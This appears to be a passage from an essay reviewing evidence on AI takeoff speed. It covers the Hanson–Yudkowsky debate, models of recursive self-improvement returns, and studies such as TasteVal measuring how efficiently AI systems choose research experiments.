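Hanson replied that innovation in most fields consists of many small improvements, spread over many organisations that copy and trade with one another. He thought that a capable mind depends more on a huge amount of accumulated knowledge than on a clever design, and that no small team could produce all that knowledge alone. He still thought AI could make the whole economy grow extremely fast, but he expected the growth to be widely shared.

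The lead a developer can gain by keeping a discovery secret is limited by the size of the discovery. Suppose everyone's algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A typical record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a 4.6 percent improvement, would then give a lead of about two weeks. A twofold gain would give less than eight months, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 2017 budgets, about 77-fold, would give four years.

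AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned Go without any human games and within days overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as a simple design surpassing centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that one narrow game is poor evidence about general abilities. He later argued that citations are about as unevenly distributed in AI research as in other fields, so there was no special reason to expect larger jumps in AI.

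Gundlach and colleagues' results support Yudkowsky on the size of insights, since two changes account for most of the gain they measured. Many separate improvements added up in training data and the NanoGPT speedrun, which fits Hanson's view better. Hanson has also been closer to the truth about how insights spread. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model, released a year later. A large insight gives its discoverer a long lead only if others cannot learn of it, and AI companies now publish much less than they did then.

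### Can AI research outrun its own difficulty?

Yudkowsky's argument also depended on AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that this does not follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

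Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling their efficiency then doubles the amount of research they do each month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research doubles. One more doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the research now happens twice as fast. Ignoring duplicated work,

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

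If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that r is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and finds that research effort has probably grown more slowly than that. Even so, a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run, and training a new model takes months. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could speed up as research advances.

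That reply is weaker if the best algorithms need ever larger training runs. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training computation to use them. If training runs stopped growing, even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would soon bring no further gain. But developers may have found such algorithms because their budgets were growing, and with fixed budgets they might have looked for different ones.

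*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a second condition. It separates how efficiently AI systems do the research tasks they can already do from how many tasks they can do. Neither kind of improvement is enough alone, because the tasks left to humans eventually hold up everything else if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability improves. The central estimate of returns is well above 1 for capability, at 3.45 (95 percent interval: 0.60 to 8.22), but only 1.07 for efficiency. The table applies the formula above to the efficiency estimate and its 95 percent interval.

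| Efficiency returns (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long |
| 1.07 | 4 percent shorter |
| 2.52 | 34 percent shorter |

Progress accelerates without limit in 49 percent of the paper's simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Unlimited acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

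*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Epoch AI's capability index to estimate that, for AI progress to accelerate on its own, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On this estimate, the feedback from better AI to faster research was not yet strong enough, though it was probably getting stronger.

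The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold can therefore depend on which of two published rates of algorithmic progress one assumes.

Companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing more data. Outsiders lack good figures for the computation used to train models since 2024, and have almost none for how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but not how large that share had become. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), conclude that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming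 and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback might also produce spurts instead of steady acceleration. If two parts of training each use half the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the total only halves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The agents quickly make the improvements within their reach, then stall until a better model arrives. On a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, agents could add about a month of professional effort to an optimisation problem before they stalled. Each new generation of models would then bring a burst of improvements, and a forecaster who measured progress during a burst would overestimate future progress.

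### How well AI chooses experiments

Computation for experiments may be the tightest limit, so it matters how much an AI researcher learns from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new research problems, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

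The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as that standard (95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the chip time. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Over nine months, efficiency would rise 1.6-fold at the old rate and eightfold at the new one.

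The quality of the final results, measured against the best human's result, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. Both trends can be real because most attempts improve slowly towards the end, so a slightly better approach can reach a given score many hours earlier without finishing much higher. A forecaster looking at the same experiments would see a sharp acceleration in one measure and a steady trend in the other.

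Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 final submissions by models for new ideas. Many combined or modified published methods, but none contained a component missing from the literature. No human submission did either, so the test may not reward invention. It does show that models can become much more efficient without the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

Real research problems are also often less clearly defined. On four problems where the researchers hid the scoring method, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other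 an estimated 77 percent of the time. However, the models in TasteVal cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts, so a larger budget might have improved their results.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research choices alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call these results naive extrapolations because the results depend on the faster trend continuing and applying to much larger experiments. The model's structure matters at least as much, since an earlier revision had made its forecast date for fully automated coding three to five years later.

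They also added the trend to the economists' calculation. If AI directed all research and no money went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget.
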